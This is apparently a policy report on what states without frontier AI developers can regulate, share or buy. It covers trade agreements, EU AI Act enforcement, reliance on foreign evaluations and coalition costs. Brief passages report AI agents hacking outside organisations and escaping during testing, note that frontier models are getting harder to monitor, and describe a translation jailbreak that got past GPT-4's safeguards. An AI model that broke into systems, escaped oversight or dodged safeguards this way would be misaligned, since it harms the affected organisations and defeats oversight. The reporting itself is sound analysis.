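Lawyers disagree about how much room this leaves for AI safety. An inquiry into one accident clearly qualifies. Routine inspection of every advanced model before sale is less certain to qualify, because it starts without any specific suspicion. The negotiators were also thinking of ordinary programs. The agreement doesn't define source code, and model weights are numbers produced by training rather than instructions written by an engineer, so a company could argue that the clause protects its weights and a regulator could dispute that.

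In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew US support for a clause similar to the USMCA's in World Trade Organization talks, to leave Congress free to regulate technology companies. The USMCA clause did not change. It formally binds all three members equally, but most of the AI software it protects is American.

### Malaysia's promises and the threat of tariffs

Newer American deals go further. In October 2025 Malaysia signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which kept the US tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19%. Malaysia promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies, and not to make them hand over source code or other technology as a condition of doing business. It also agreed to consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement with another country if the agreement "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests".

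The last promise resembles the draft Pax Silica letter, but Malaysia's government signed this one. A Malaysian minister negotiating digital rules with China, or perhaps with the EU, would have to consider the American reaction before the talks finished, although the promise does not give Washington a veto.

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind those tariffs does not authorise tariffs. Malaysia had made concessions to limit a tariff that the president had no power to impose under that law. The administration can still threaten tariffs under other trade laws.

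Trump has applied the same pressure without any agreement. In August 2025 he threatened "substantial additional Tariffs" on countries with digital taxes or regulations that he considered discriminatory, and limits on their access to American chips. That December his trade representative threatened to retaliate against European service companies over the EU's treatment of American technology firms, and named Mistral as a possible target.

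Such threats can work, as they did when Canada dropped its digital tax in 2025. But Washington might not fight as hard over a rule on reporting AI accidents, because the rule would cost American companies much less than a tax.

### What Mexico could still require

Mexico, an adopter state that borders a frontier power, faces these pressures together. It has no frontier developer and is not a member of Pax Silica, but it sends more than four-fifths of its exports to the United States.

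Suppose Mexico's Congress wanted safety rules for the models used in the country's hospitals and banks. The table shows how the digital trade chapter would probably treat some of the options if the developer were American.

| What Mexico might require | Likely position under the USMCA digital chapter |
|---|---|
| Test results from running the model through its API | Allowed, because the testers never see the code |
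| A published safety framework and accident reports | Allowed, if the rule treats Mexican and American companies alike |
| Source code during an inquiry into one hospital accident | Allowed, with confidentiality |
| Source code from every developer before sale | Probably barred, unless Mexico can justify it under an exception such as protecting health |
| Model weights before sale | Unclear |
| Source code as a term of a government contract | Allowed, because the chapter does not cover government purchasing |
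| Servers on Mexican soil as a condition of doing business | Barred for most companies |

Mexico could therefore copy most of California's law without breaching the source-code clause. It would have more trouble with a stricter system in which officials inspected a model's inner workings before anyone could use it. Because government purchasing is exempt, the public institutions that run much of Mexico's health care could write tougher terms into their contracts.

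The clause protects only companies from the three member countries. Mexico could demand source code from a developer based in China but not from OpenAI, so the agreement gives American companies an advantage regardless of how safe their models are.

A dispute over genetically modified corn suggests what might happen if Mexico regulated AI too strictly. In 2023 Mexico banned such corn in tortillas and dough, citing health. The United States challenged the restrictions under the USMCA, and in December 2024 a panel found that Mexico had not based them on a proper scientific assessment. Mexico withdrew them in February 2025. The panel applied the agreement's food safety rules, which do not govern software. But a Mexican rule against a harm that no model has yet caused could face a similar demand for proof, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

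Mexico can win cases too. In January 2023 a panel sided with Mexico and Canada over how to count the North American content of cars, but the United States did not change its method in the next two years. Mexico could have retaliated with tariffs, at the risk of a wider dispute with its largest export market.

The agreement's review process also gives the United States a regular chance to seek tighter digital rules in exchange for certainty about car exports. The first joint review fell due on 1 July 2026. If all three governments confirm that they want to continue, the agreement runs for another 16 years from that date. Until they do, they have to meet every year, and if they never do, the agreement expires in 2036.

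The USMCA also limits Mexico's freedom to turn to China. Under Article 32.10, if one member signs a free trade agreement with a "non-market country", the other two may end the USMCA with six months' notice and replace it with a deal between themselves. Joining WAICO would not trigger the clause, because WAICO is not a free trade agreement, but Washington would almost certainly object, judging by its draft letter.

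Mexico has an advantage that few adopters share, because its factories assemble many of the servers that American AI companies use. Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer, has been building a very large plant near Guadalajara for Nvidia's systems. A tariff on servers from Mexico would make data centres in Texas more expensive.

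## What can a state without frontier models regulate on its own?

A state without a frontier developer can decide who may sell, buy and use AI within its borders. It has far less power over how a company in California trains and tests a model. The European Union is the main exception, because it can fine foreign developers a share of their worldwide revenue. It gained that power only in August 2026, and no such fine had become public by late November.

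Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, compared provisions on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU. They looked for model testing, reporting of serious incidents, duties to assess large-scale risks, and bans with some way to detect breaches. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of these subjects. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU no law required developers to have their models evaluated.

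### Six domestic tools

| Tool | What the government needs to know | Who does the work | Can a foreign developer avoid it by leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions of sale | What each version of a model can do and how it performs in tests | Model testers and lawyers | Yes |
| Duties on deployers | How hospitals, banks and schools use the model | Existing inspectors with some AI training | No, but local users lose the model |
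| Procurement terms | What the ministry needs and what rival suppliers offer | Contract lawyers and a few engineers | Yes, by not bidding |
| Liability | What went wrong in one case | Judges and expert witnesses | Only for future sales, if a court can reach its assets |
| Incident reporting | What users saw, and the developer's records | A small team that sorts reports and follows them up | Partly, because local users can still report |
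| Reliance on foreign tests | The foreign report, and proof that the model is the same | A few reviewers | Yes, but complying costs it little |

Setting conditions of sale looks like the strongest tool for a state without frontier models. Kenya already charges value-added tax on foreign digital services, and it could require a licence to sell AI to hospitals, so Schwab and colleagues go too far when they describe frontier developers as companies that these states cannot "license or tax". But the licence would influence only developers that want Kenyan customers, and it would do little about open-weight models.

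Duties on deployers, the organisations that put a model to use, are easier to enforce because a hospital can't move abroad. A health ministry can require hospitals to record the model's advice and have a plan in case the model becomes unavailable. Britain relies mostly on its existing regulators for such rules. Ritchie and colleagues report that the government acknowledged the drawbacks of this approach in 2021, including contradictory rules and overlapping powers. Four British regulators already had a joint forum for sharing what they learned about digital issues. A small country could go further and have one AI team serve all its regulators.

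A government can ask for terms as a customer that it might struggle to impose by law. Since 2019, a Canadian directive has required federal departments that automate decisions about people to keep the right to test proprietary software for a specific audit or investigation. A contract can also require test results, notice before the supplier changes the model, and several months of service after either side cancels. These terms cover much of the hospital market in countries where the state runs most hospitals. But a ministry with a small budget may have to accept the supplier's standard contract.

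A state can make AI developers liable for harm without creating a new agency, but injured people need evidence and someone to sue. Revised EU rules for products sold from 9 December 2026 treat software as a product, so an injured person has to prove a defect but not negligence. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the person can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's European representative. Courts can also order the defendant to disclose evidence. If a smaller state copied these rules, people could still sue a local reseller with assets after a developer left, although some resellers might refuse to take that risk.

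A state can also start incident reporting with local users. Schwab and colleagues found that most reporting duties use channels from older regulatory regimes and apply to organisations that regulators already supervise. They also found no system for adding up related incidents that are individually too small to report, and no duty to report near misses. If a model suggests the wrong dose of one drug once in each of 300 clinics, a national office with a simple database could spot the pattern that no single clinic would see.

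The developer's account of an incident is harder to get, even for the EU. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet.

### How small medicines regulators use foreign tests

Many countries can't fully assess every new medicine, so their regulators practise "reliance". The World Health Organization defines this as giving significant weight to another authority's assessment while remaining responsible for the decision.

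In one WHO procedure, a manufacturer applies to sell a medicine that the WHO has already assessed, and agrees to let the national regulator read the confidential assessment reports. The regulator confirms that the product is the same, considers local matters such as labelling and storage in hot weather, and aims to decide within 90 days. It can still refuse the application. Singapore has a similar route for medicines that at least two of its chosen foreign agencies have approved. This route takes about 60 working days instead of 270.

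An AI regulator would need a foreign evaluation report it could trust, proof that the local model was the one evaluated, and a check on local conditions. Good reports are scarce. The US government's tests are secret, and Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its findings. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes some results but doesn't certify models as safe to sell.

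Proving that a hosted model is still the same is also difficult, because the developer can change it overnight without changing its name. A regulator could require a version number and notice of changes. Local checks matter because safeguards may work less well in some languages. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. For 79% of the requests, at least one translation got past GPT-4's safeguards. Newer models may do better, but a clinic whose patients speak Zulu can't establish that from a test in English.

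A state could rely on foreign regulators more cheaply by following their enforcement. For example, its law could require local sellers to suspend a model and warn customers if the EU recalls it. Countries already do something similar in competition cases, copying EU investigations because the EU has paid for the expensive work. But they risk copying mistakes too. A state that had automatically followed the American order of June 2026 would have withdrawn Fable 5 without knowing whether the order made anyone safer. Its regulator would therefore need the power to keep a product on sale despite foreign enforcement.

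### The five conditions for a Brussels effect

Small states may get some protection without passing a law if developers follow another market's rules everywhere. Bradford (2012) named this pattern in *The Brussels Effect* and argued that the EU exports its standards without needing treaties or other countries' cooperation. A company might change its product worldwide, which she calls a de facto effect, or a foreign government might copy the EU's law, which she calls a de jure effect.

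In a later interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, listed five conditions that have to hold together:

1. The market is so large that few global companies can ignore it.
2. Its regulators have the skill and resources to enforce their rules.
3. Its politicians want strict rules.
4. The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital.
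5. Companies find it better to follow one standard everywhere than to divide their products by market.

The theory of the California effect already included market size and the savings from making one product for all markets. Bradford added the regulator's capacity and the difficulty of moving whatever is being regulated to another jurisdiction. She also noted that companies may keep one standard for legal, technical or reputational reasons, even when they could make separate versions.

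### What the AI Act requires of model developers

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. They must all prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

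The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. EU officials can also designate smaller models, so they could designate Kimi K2 Thinking even though it falls below both thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the EU covers more models, risks and types of harm than any American state.

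These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

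The EU has mostly delayed other parts of the Act. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and education, to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2028. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment also widened the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The EU therefore went ahead with duties on foreign developers, which few others could enforce, and postponed the rules on use, which a small state could copy fairly easily.

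### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

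By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach. A company could argue that the duties did not apply because it had not yet placed the model on the EU market. Regulators could reply that the duty to manage risks must begin before release to prevent harm.

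In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging EU leaders to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. The signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves.

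Checking those statements will require staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible had 36 staff when the powers took effect. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the unit, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential channel for whistleblowers. National authorities are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their main contact for supervising the market.

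The EU clearly meets the first of Bradford's conditions, with about 450 million people and high incomes. It partly meets the second and third, because it has strict rules for developers but few people to enforce them, and it has postponed other parts of the law. The fourth condition holds for selling models, because European customers stay where they are, but not for training and testing them, which a company can do entirely in the United States.

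### Can developers make a separate European model?

Bradford's fifth condition is the most disputed. Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph's argument that companies can comply with AI rules one market at a time. Under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, companies had to rebuild how they stored and processed data, and keeping a second, weaker system made little sense. But an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the full paperwork only to Europeans. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because future rules might require changes to the model itself.

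Schwab and colleagues also report that Iradukunda disagrees. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to comply with the Act, safety measures apply to the model rather than to each product built from it. Making a different model for each market would be expensive, so signatories would follow the code globally. Most leading American developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

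Some duties are easier than others to confine to one market. Companies can easily write separate documents for each country, and they can limit some safeguards on a hosted model by region, such as a filter that runs only on European requests. Removing dangerous material before pre-training is much harder to do for one market, because it could mean training twice. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) calls this "early forking", where a developer has to change something basic at an early stage and then maintain two versions. A clinic in Nairobi gains most from changes that are hard to separate by country, but the EU AI Act largely lets developers choose how to reduce their risks.

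Before the Act was final, Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of it to produce both kinds of Brussels effect. They thought a "Washington effect" was unlikely because they did not expect the United States to adopt stricter rules than the EU. Yet in June 2026 the US government removed two models worldwide with a single order. Adopter states can't copy this, because it relied on direct power over an American company. The EU's influence is hard to measure, because California also requires safety frameworks and a company that publishes one may be responding to either law.

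### South Korea, Vietnam and Brazil

Smaller markets have borrowed some European ideas. Bradford argues that EU laws are easy to copy because they are detailed and exist in many languages, and that copying lets a country with fewer officials use the work of a better-resourced agency. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, report critics' concern that such laws may fit poorer countries badly because their economies, social norms and ability to enforce rules differ. A country that copies a law has less drafting work to do but still needs its own inspectors to enforce it.

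South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Its strictest safety duties start at 10^26 training operations, as in California, and include identifying and reducing risks throughout a model's life. Large foreign companies without a Korean office have to appoint a local representative whom the regulator can contact. But the largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Frontier developers could easily afford that, so their reputation and wish to sell in Korea give them stronger reasons to comply.

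Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. It sorts systems by risk and applies most duties to those that could seriously harm people. Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a contact point in the country. Systems already in use generally have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health, education and finance.

Brazil has proposed going further. Its Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 with duties for general-purpose models and fines of up to 50 million reais (roughly $9 million) per violation. The bill still needed the lower house's approval, and Schwab and colleagues described Brazil in August 2026 as "legislating". They also found that Kenya and Nigeria were still drafting some of the most demanding proposals for AI providers.

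Schwab and colleagues found that in all twenty jurisdictions, bans on what people do with AI outnumbered bans on what a system can do by nearly four to one. Bans on use are easier to enforce without access to the model, but authorities usually have to wait until someone breaks them.

### When companies withheld products

Companies have sometimes kept products out of a market because of its rules, but a withdrawal can be short and end with the company making changes. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to their data being used for training.

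In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority barred Meta from training AI on Brazilians' posts, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it disobeyed. Meta suspended its generative AI tools in the country. At the end of August the authority allowed the training to resume after Meta agreed to tell users about it and make it easier to object. The fine was trivial for Meta, but Brazil is a large market, with many millions of Facebook and WhatsApp users.

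Europeans have waited longer for some AI products. Google's Bard chatbot reached the EU two months after its wide release in May 2023. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its AI features in the EU, blaming EU competition rules, and brought them to iPhones there the following spring. Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 excluded companies and individuals based in the EU, although the files were still easy to copy. Bard did not reach Canada until February 2024, even though Canada had no AI law.

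Meta's withdrawal of news in Canada has lasted much longer. In 2023, Canada passed a law to make large platforms pay news publishers. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram for Canadians. Google needed news for its search engine more than Meta needed it for social media. Similarly, a company is more likely to give up one AI feature in a small country than its main product in Europe.

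These disputes were about privacy, competition and news, so they are only indirect evidence about frontier safety rules. A rule that delayed a new model by six months everywhere would cost its developer much more than an age check would, so the developer would have a stronger reason to stay out of the market.

### How many states does it take?

The two-host game shows when a threat from customers could work. In its first version, each host gained 1 by choosing light rules, whatever the other did. Suppose adopter states impose a market penalty on each host with light rules, perhaps by refusing to buy from its developers. Strict rules become the better choice once the penalty exceeds 1.

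If each adopter can impose a penalty of 0.2, host A faces these payoffs:

| Adopters acting together | Total penalty | A's payoff if B is strict | A's payoff if B is light |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2 | Light 5.8, strict 5 | Light 0.8, strict 0 |
| Five | 1.0 | Light 5, strict 5 | Light 0, strict 0 |
| Six | 1.2 | Light 4.8, strict 5 | Light −0.2, strict 0 |

A penalty from one state does not change a host's choice, and penalties from five only make the host indifferent between strict and light rules. With six, strict rules are better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. In general, *n* states that can each impose a penalty *q* make strict rules the better choice when *n* × *q* is greater than *m* − *h*, a host's net gain from light rules.

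If the threat works, nobody has to carry it out, because both hosts choose strict rules. But if the hosts don't believe it, the adopters would have to carry it out, and each would lose useful products. With exactly six states, a host can defeat the threat by offering one of them cheap chips or lower tariffs to leave the group. If there are seven, each may hope that the other six will take the risk. American trade pressure would add to the losses for all of them.

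The penalty could also be smaller, because when computing power is scarce, a developer that loses customers in Kenya can use the same chips to serve customers in Texas and may lose almost no revenue. But there is little evidence that safety rules move much investment, so the hosts' gain from light rules may also be well below 1. If it were 0.3, two of these adopters would be enough.

### Should adopters stop trying to influence developers?

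In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues that middle powers should give up this kind of leverage. He is addressing campaigners who want these countries to influence AI development in the United States and China. He concedes that rules like the EU's formally govern only market entry, but he counts them as rules on development because a developer has to change how it works if the market is too important to leave.

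Leicht's first objection is that the approach no longer works. Foreign rules work best when officials settle them quietly and companies adapt before politicians notice, as happened to some extent with the GDPR. AI is now too prominent for that. If an EU rule became truly burdensome, he expects the affected developer to ask the US government for help, and he doubts that even a Democratic administration would welcome European control. He also asks whether the AI Act's transparency duties add enough to California's to justify the effort.

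He also thinks the attempt does harm. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as foreign interference, and voters in middle powers may distrust campaigners who use their country's limited influence on a global cause. Those campaigners then have less say over national AI policy, where the same people and money could do more good.

Leicht recommends that states without frontier models work on deployment instead. They would build defences against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, and plan for a future in which income moves from local workers to American companies that local governments can't easily tax. He also warns that badly prepared countries could become unstable or start conflicts. Countries that supply parts of the chip industry might try to halt AI development by cutting off supplies if their prospects became desperate enough, despite the great harm to themselves.

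One reply is that rules on use can't replace rules on the model. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. A country can punish someone for making them, but the developer's training data and safety work determine whether the model can make them. Similarly, a hospital can supervise its doctors but can't repair a hidden fault in a model it rents. Deployment therefore goes better if someone can make the developer share test results and report faults.

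Schwab and colleagues also tested Leicht's scepticism against the laws themselves, and their findings partly support him. Most of the jurisdictions they studied have set up ways to observe models but have not imposed duties on the companies that make them. However, Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many domestic gaps without first agreeing internationally on, for example, which capabilities to ban. That would be compatible with much of what Leicht wants.

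The EU is the market with the best chance of regulating successfully, and its enforcement is the best available test of Leicht's prediction. So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. Leicht will have underestimated the EU if the Commission orders a leading American developer to change or withdraw a model and the company complies, but he will have been right about it if the US government intervenes and the Commission backs down.

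His advice is more convincing for a small country acting alone. Suppose its government can hire ten AI specialists. If all ten write a licensing system for frontier models, OpenAI can avoid it by leaving the country, and no specialists are left to help the hospitals. The government could instead assign nine to hospital rules, contracts and repairs to government servers, and have the tenth ask all suppliers for the safety documents that California already requires them to publish.

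## Should states without frontier models build, share or buy AI capacity?

Most states without frontier models should buy access to them, share costs too large for one country, and keep an open-weight model ready in case a supplier cuts them off. Only a large group of rich countries could build its own frontier model. It would cost about $500 billion, and the governments that could afford it show little sign of trying.

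Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four strategies, which governments combine in practice. A country can specialise in one part of the AI supply chain, align with the United States or China, share capacity with other countries, or hedge by mixing suppliers.

### Specialising in something others need

A country that makes something AI developers can't buy elsewhere can ask for something in return. The Netherlands has ASML, the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Taiwan has TSMC, which manufactures the chips Nvidia designs. South Korea has SK Hynix and Samsung, two of the three big makers of the memory those chips need.

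Such positions take decades and a lot of money to build, and a government that starts now has to guess what will be scarce in the 2030s. A country can also lose what it already has to foreign buyers. Chatham House now counts Google's 2014 purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind, for more than $500 million, as a major strategic loss, although many saw the price at the time as a compliment to British AI. It recommends that governments take powers to block similar sales.

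*The Future's Not Set*, an essay by guywj, argues that being home to ASML, a bottleneck in the supply of chipmaking equipment, brought the Netherlands more American pressure and almost no influence in negotiations over export controls, because the United States could push back through security, finance and trade. According to Brookings, American export rules also cover some chip equipment made abroad with American technology, so the Dutch can't freely offer that equipment to other customers.

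The essay proposes bargaining as a group. Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese chip equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise would be harder to ignore together than separately. The members would ask for guaranteed access to American frontier models. If the group fell apart, they would have learned that they could not stay together after spending much less than $500 billion.

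It is less clear whether such a group should make threats. Stanford FSI warns that this kind of leverage may work only once, because customers start looking for other suppliers as soon as a country uses it. Brookings advises against treating these positions as weapons, since the dependence is mutual and gives both sides reason to hold back. That is probably the right public position, but a group that ruled out ever withholding anything would have little to bargain with if officials in Washington stopped worrying about their own dependence.

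Minerals and energy are weaker assets for most countries. Buyers can stockpile metals and open mines elsewhere, although new mines take years. In a Carnegie Endowment financial model of data centres, the time it takes to get power affects returns more than electricity costs or tax breaks do. Cheap hydropower is therefore less of an advantage for a country with a five-year queue for grid connections.

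### Aligning with a superpower, in writing

The Emirates aligned with the United States, trading investment and promises about China for American chips. A country that aligns this way gets good technology quickly without paying to develop it. But it may have to accept its patron's standards and give up the rival's products, and it is vulnerable if the patron changes its policy. Chatham House calls the sensible version "informed dependence", in which the government puts in writing what each side owes and when service may stop, and keeps engineers who can evaluate the foreign systems.

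Countries now import AI mostly through subscriptions, API accounts and free downloads, none of which guarantees supply. Leicht wants governments to sign framework agreements with developers that cover the state's own use and set minimum terms for private companies. To limit price rises, he suggests that data-centre contracts let the country switch to another developer's model. To get through shortages, the country should buy from data centres in several places, because nobody can stockpile AI capacity. In case of a complete cut-off, he suggests secure domestic servers for national security work and a weaker model from a dependable ally.

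The country also needs something to trade. Leicht would prefer that it build data centres quickly and rent them to American developers, who would promise in return to sell there whatever they sell at home. He would rather the country make this deal with companies than with Washington, because a company with billions of dollars at stake abroad would lobby against a US order that shut out its foreign customers.

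If Canada had signed such a contract with Anthropic in May, the company would still have had to switch off Fable 5 under the June order, because a private contract can't override an export control. The contract could have required Anthropic to pay for a substitute, which might have given it more reason to fight the order. Agreements between governments are not obviously safer. Leicht thought the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States came closest to what he wanted, but it had stalled by the time he wrote.

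### The $500 billion model

Training is the part of AI that countries could most usefully pay for together. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, compares it to writing a book, which costs the same however many copies are printed. Several countries could train one model, and each could then run a copy on its own machines under its own law. The essay also says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Some of them have since moved to American companies, so a joint project would have to persuade them to leave.

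Just after the US government shut down Fable 5, Leicht (2026) estimated in *The Moonshot* that the project would cost about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| Three million advanced Nvidia chips, and data centres to hold them | $275–300 billion |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other measures to keep voters on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
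| Buying the useful parts of existing developers such as Mistral and Cohere | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American AI coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht calls these estimates informed guesses, and some are imprecise. He budgets $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers at $5 million to $8 million a year, but their pay would come to less than $5 billion over four years. The discrepancy is only about 1% of the total, and chips and data centres would make up most of the cost however it was calculated.

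Governments would provide most of the money and own the resulting company. Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would risk their security ties with the United States, and he expects the US government to tempt members away one at a time. If all went well, the project might release a frontier model about two years after it began.

Brookings reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. The project's $125 billion a year is less than a fifth of that. The comparison is a little unfair, because those companies need much of their equipment to serve billions of customers, and Leicht sized the project to match one American developer. But the American companies will keep expanding while the coalition negotiates. A few days after the essay, Leicht said that every six months of delay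 would add about $100 billion to the project's cost.

European governments have so far discussed much smaller sums. In July the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories" (large AI data centres), offering up to €10 billion in public money. With the private investment the Commission hopes to attract, the programme would total about $35 billion, or 7% of Leicht's figure.

Getting the chips may be even harder than finding the money. The three million chips, about 125 times the number in the German supercomputer Jupiter, would all come from an American company, and Washington could refuse to export them to a project designed to escape its control. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would threaten to withhold lithography machines, raw materials and perhaps memory chips, and hope that Nvidia, which depends on them, would lobby for chip sales to continue.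 Using its bargaining power to buy chips would leave the coalition with little to secure access to American models.

The project would also need American coding agents at the start, and according to Leicht, Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rivals. The project would therefore initially depend on the United States in two ways, even though its aim is to end that dependence. Leicht doesn't expect any of this to happen. He wanted to show what real independence costs, so that governments would stop confusing it with much smaller grants to national champions.

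### Cheaper things to share

Leicht also rejects the compromise of a shared model that stays a little behind the leaders. He argues that if the United States restricts access to the best models, a slightly weaker one won't protect anyone, and if it doesn't, countries can buy American models.

In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo recommend that compromise, an open-weight model one or two tiers behind the frontier. They argue that customers can often switch models with a small software change, so weaker models keep everyone's prices down. When they wrote, the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 cost $1.15 per million output tokens (pieces of words), against $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

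Leicht's either-or leaves out a temporary loss of access, like the one in June that lasted 19 days. During that time, a slightly older model could have kept a hospital's software running, but it might not have protected a bank from an attacker with a better model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo need to explain why anyone should pay for another open model when Chinese companies give theirs away. The best reason is that a coalition could promise its members the next version, while nobody can hold a Chinese company to such a promise.

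Brookings recommends that a coalition of countries pool only what needs scale, such as large training runs, data centres, testing and some datasets, while each country builds its own applications on top. It suggests concentrating on factories, power grids, railways and hospitals, where American companies are less entrenched and buyers care who controls the system. China accounted for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024, so the coalition couldn't beat Chinese suppliers on price.

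Japan has started on the industrial route with Noetra, an initiative with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and other machines. Its planned cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it too depends on American export policy. Brookings expects the industrial route to need several hundred billion dollars over several years, which is not far from Leicht's figure. It is still a safer investment than a frontier project, because it can leave factories with better robots even if it is only half finished, whereas an incomplete frontier project leaves a second-rate model.

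Governments could pay for some of this through purchases they make anyway. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. Half a percent of that is €10 billion, as much as the whole public contribution to the gigafactories, and it would recur every year. Brookings proposes that governments commit a fixed share of their spending in chosen categories and open those orders to each other's suppliers. A company with a signed order can borrow against it. Airbus had launch customers and one company responsible for delivery, whereas Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had a standards association and little capital, and never produced a competitor to the big American clouds.

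World trade rules limit how far public bodies can favour particular suppliers, with exceptions for security. Officials required to buy local products may also end up with bad ones. Leicht complains about French civil servants who struggle with a homegrown video-call system for five minutes and then make a phone call instead. Countries can avoid that problem by pooling orders to get better terms from any supplier, including American ones.

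### Hedging, with open weights as the fallback

Japan also hedges. It uses Nvidia chips and American clouds, works with domestic companies such as SoftBank, and invests in Japanese-language models for government services. A country that hedges can replace a supplier that fails or raises its prices, but it needs skilled staff to make the different systems work together. Chatham House thinks the approach suits countries like Japan and Singapore that can afford such staff. Hedging tends to fail gradually, as data formats and staff training tie a ministry to one supplier without anyone choosing that outcome. Chatham House also warns that mixing American, Chinese and European suppliers may make all three suspicious, especially in defence and critical infrastructure.

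Open-weight models make hedging cheaper, because a downloaded copy keeps working even if the developer raises its prices, goes bankrupt or has to cut off foreign users. The hardware is affordable for limited uses. The largest K2 Horizon model has 375 billion weights, which take up about one byte each in the compressed version its developer publishes, so the file is about 375 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least five chips and in practice a standard server with eight. Such a server costs a few hundred thousand dollars and draws about 10 kilowatts.

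Serving a whole population would take far more hardware. Suppose the server can generate 1,000 tokens a second across all its users. If ten million people each used 5,000 tokens a day, the country would need nearly 600 servers on average, and more at busy times. It is therefore much easier to protect a ministry or a hospital network with open weights than to protect an economy. Downloaded weights also stay the same while attackers' tools improve.

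Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Running one on a local server doesn't send data to China, unlike using DeepSeek's own app, which has faced bans in German app stores over data protection. But Chinese companies could stop publishing their best models, or Beijing could make them stop. Leicht suspects this might happen once other countries rely on the releases. Users usually can't inspect the training data, and no test can rule out hidden behaviour in the weights. A careful government would keep copies of several models from different countries. These could include Switzerland's Apertus, a fully open model designed for outsiders to audit.

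European companies could spread their risks by renting computing power in the Gulf. AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* argues that Saudi and Emirati data centres need customers, and that American conditions on the chips limit whom they can serve. European developers raise fewer security concerns than Chinese ones, and they want alternatives to American cloud providers.

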